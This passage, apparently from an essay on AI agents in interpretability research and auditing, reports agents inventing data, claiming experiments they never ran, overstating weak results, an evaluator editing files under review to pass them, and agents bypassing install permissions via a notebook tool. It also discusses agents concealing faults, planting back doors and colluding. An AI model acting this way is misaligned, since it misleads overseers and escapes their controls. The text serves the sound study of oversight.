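(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

The clean report has reduced the risk from 20 per cent to about 5. But if the agent finds only 20 per cent of faults, the risk after a clean report is still about 17 per cent. Planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones, so a clean report may reduce the risk much less than calculated. To make planted faults more realistic, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

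Repeating an audit may not help much either. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on planted behaviours. If each behaviour has an even chance of being found in every run, ten runs will all miss a given behaviour only about once in 1,000 cases. But if the agent finds the same half of the behaviours every time, ten runs will miss as many as one. AuditBench's success rates differ widely between targets, so agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Repeated runs are therefore better for comparing two agents, or for detecting that a new version has become worse, than for certifying that a model is safe.

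### Checking the report against the code

An agent's report can also describe experiments that never took place. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued that the main difficulty was no longer getting agents to run experiments but reviewing and trusting their work. Tan's group at the University of Chicago built MechEvalAgent for this purpose, and Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it works. It receives the research plan, code, data and report, and makes three kinds of check:

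- *Coherence.* Did the code carry out the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
- *Reproducibility.* Does the code run, and does a repetition give the same results? The agent that repeats the experiment can't see the original report, which prevents it from copying the answers. Another agent compares the two sets of results.
- *Generalisation.* Does the finding hold for another model, new data or a related task?

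The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability research projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by repeating published work and ten by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent found at least one coherence failure in 80 per cent of the projects and at least one reproducibility failure in over 90 per cent, though many of these were ordinary problems such as missing packages.

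Some failures were more serious. Tan describes an agent that claimed to have run ablations when its code contained none, and others that presented non-causal checks as causal evidence. In one case, the "validation" never ran the target model and only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started with.

An agent that studied the Mary-and-John task concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the circuit it had found. But the circuit's performance was −4.2 per cent of the full model's, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit was important.

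People's work had gaps too. One human-written project reported attacks on a model and an analysis of its activations, but its published files contained no code for either. The researchers may well have run these experiments and left out the code, but outsiders can't verify them without it.

Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more. In one case that the human reviewer missed, an agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 from only the first 20 examples without mentioning this, while the full dataset gave 0.72. The experts also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed, including a figure that an agent had presented as an average over several tasks although it came from one.

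The count of extra failures probably makes MechEvalAgent look better than it is. It ran three times and a failure in any run counted, while only one expert reviewed each project. Some disagreements were about minor matters, such as whether repeated code is redundant. The three experts rated the quality of its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were also among its developers. The comparison with weaker versions is more convincing. Agreement with the experts was above 80 per cent for the full system but averaged about 45 per cent when the evaluator could not run the code.

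MechEvalAgent is built on Claude Code, so using it shifts some of the trust from the research agent to the evaluator. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged. The developers restricted its access to files and monitored changes, which is more dependable than adding another instruction. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. Its best use may be to point to a line of code or a number that a person can check in a few minutes, since the experts took an average of 2.2 hours to review a project from scratch.

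### Errors in everyday research

*You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similar problems from several months of the company's work. Developers can run tests to see whether a program works, but research results have no equivalent test. An agent has to judge whether to accept a negative result or keep trying, and Goodfire found that its agents tended to be too optimistic.

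Some agents took shortcuts, sometimes inventing data that showed the expected trend when they couldn't download a dataset. Others presented weak results as good ones by, for example, calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" or emphasising the one input in 100 that worked. Agents also mistook bugs for discoveries and accepted a suspicious accuracy of 100 per cent.

These errors require different checks. Rerunning the code won't expose invented data if the code generates the same data again, so someone has to trace where the data came from. A checker can detect selective reporting by looking at all 100 results. Rerunning the code will also reproduce a perfect score caused by a bug, so the checker needs a control experiment, such as shuffling the correct answers and checking whether accuracy falls to chance.

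Goodfire has a second agent review finished experiments or watch running experiments for shortcuts. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and treats agreement between them as a form of replication. This works best when the agents use different methods, because copies of the same model may make the same mistake. The agents work in notebooks that keep the code, results and comments together, so people can review them more easily. Goodfire still considers human checking the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

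It also reports that when permission settings stopped agents from installing software in the usual way, some found that they could install it through the notebook tool, which bypassed the controls. A developer who restricts an agent therefore has to restrict every way it can run code.

### The case for bounded systems

Some researchers would prefer not to depend on general agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a task of limited scope and duration. A translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, even as it becomes more capable. In interpretability, separate services could write test inputs, label features and criticise the labels, while people decide how to use the results.

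Drexler allows these services to have broad knowledge. Good translation may require knowledge of sport, history and chemistry, and he argues that a system can have all of this knowledge and still perform only one task. The proposal is therefore compatible with the breadth version of the general-model requirement, but it conflicts with open-ended agents that pursue long-term goals.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a different design, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other estimates the probability of answers to questions. The system has no goals of its own and keeps no memory between questions. To advance a study, it proposes experiments that should reduce the uncertainty about which theory is true, and people carry them out. The expected value of an experiment is its *information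 gain*:

gain = H(T) − E[H(T | O)]

H(T) is the uncertainty about the theory T before the experiment, and E[H(T | O)] is the average uncertainty that remains once the outcome O is known. Suppose two theories of an attention head are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. One theory is that the head finds recipients only after verbs of giving, and the other is that it finds whoever is not acting, after any verb. Testing another sentence about giving has a gain of zero, because both theories predict the same result. Testing a sentence about talking has a gain of one bit, because they predict different results.

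Scientist AI is a research plan, and the system it proposes would still be general. Bengio and colleagues think specialised models may be enough for many scientific problems, at least for now. Where a problem needs wider creativity, they suggest training narrow models on the output of a general Scientist AI.

The plan suits interpretability in one respect, because software can run most of the experiments. But if software also returned each result to the model and prompted it for the next experiment, the system would be close to an agent again. Bengio and colleagues describe feeding outputs and new observations back into the system as the way to make it an agent. A person would have to stay in the loop, or the designers would need another way to keep the system from acquiring goals.

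A major safety concern is that an untrusted agent could deceive the people who use it for safety research, for example by suggesting code with a hidden back door. Even an agent that doesn't intend to deceive could share the faults of the model it studies, especially if both came from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

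Drexler argues that deliberate collusion would be fragile. Developers could use many different critics, give each one only the information it needs, and prevent them from remembering earlier cases. A single honest critic could then expose a false answer. This is a good argument about collusion, but the same safeguards are less effective against a shared blind spot, which requires no cooperation. More critics help with a blind spot only if at least one was trained differently enough not to have it.

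### Why a general investigator may still be worth using

There are options between a narrow tool and the most powerful agent available, such as an agent built on a weaker general model. AuditBench's investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in EleutherAI's work an open model, Llama 3 70B, wrote reasonably good labels, though somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Using an existing model like these doesn't require anyone to build a more dangerous one. A weaker model is probably also less able to maintain a consistent deception, but it will miss more faults and may share the target's blind spots.

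Independent checks reduce the need to trust an agent, but they work better on faults it reports than on faults it conceals. People can test a reported fault by reproducing the behaviour or repeating the intervention, so a false report wastes their time but is unlikely to pass the check. If the agent conceals a fault, there may be nothing to check. Using an untrusted agent to search for problems is therefore reasonable, but releasing a model because that agent found none is much riskier.

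Developers can make concealment harder by secretly including models with planted faults among the targets. An agent that leaves too many of these faults unreported is either unable to find them or unwilling to disclose them, so its clean reports deserve little weight. The method stops working if the agent can recognise the planted faults, since it could report those and conceal the real ones. Using agents from several developers offers some protection against this, and against faults that one family of models tends to share.

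Replacing the general model with narrow tools also carries a safety risk, because some faults would go unnoticed. Goodfire gives an example from a model of DNA that behaved differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent that knows biology recognises these as stop codons, which mark where a cell should stop building a protein, while a machine learning specialist might see three arbitrary strings. A narrow tool could flag the pattern only if its designer had thought to include stop codons. Human experts could supply the missing knowledge, but someone would have to find the right expert for each target before anyone knew what the fault concerned.
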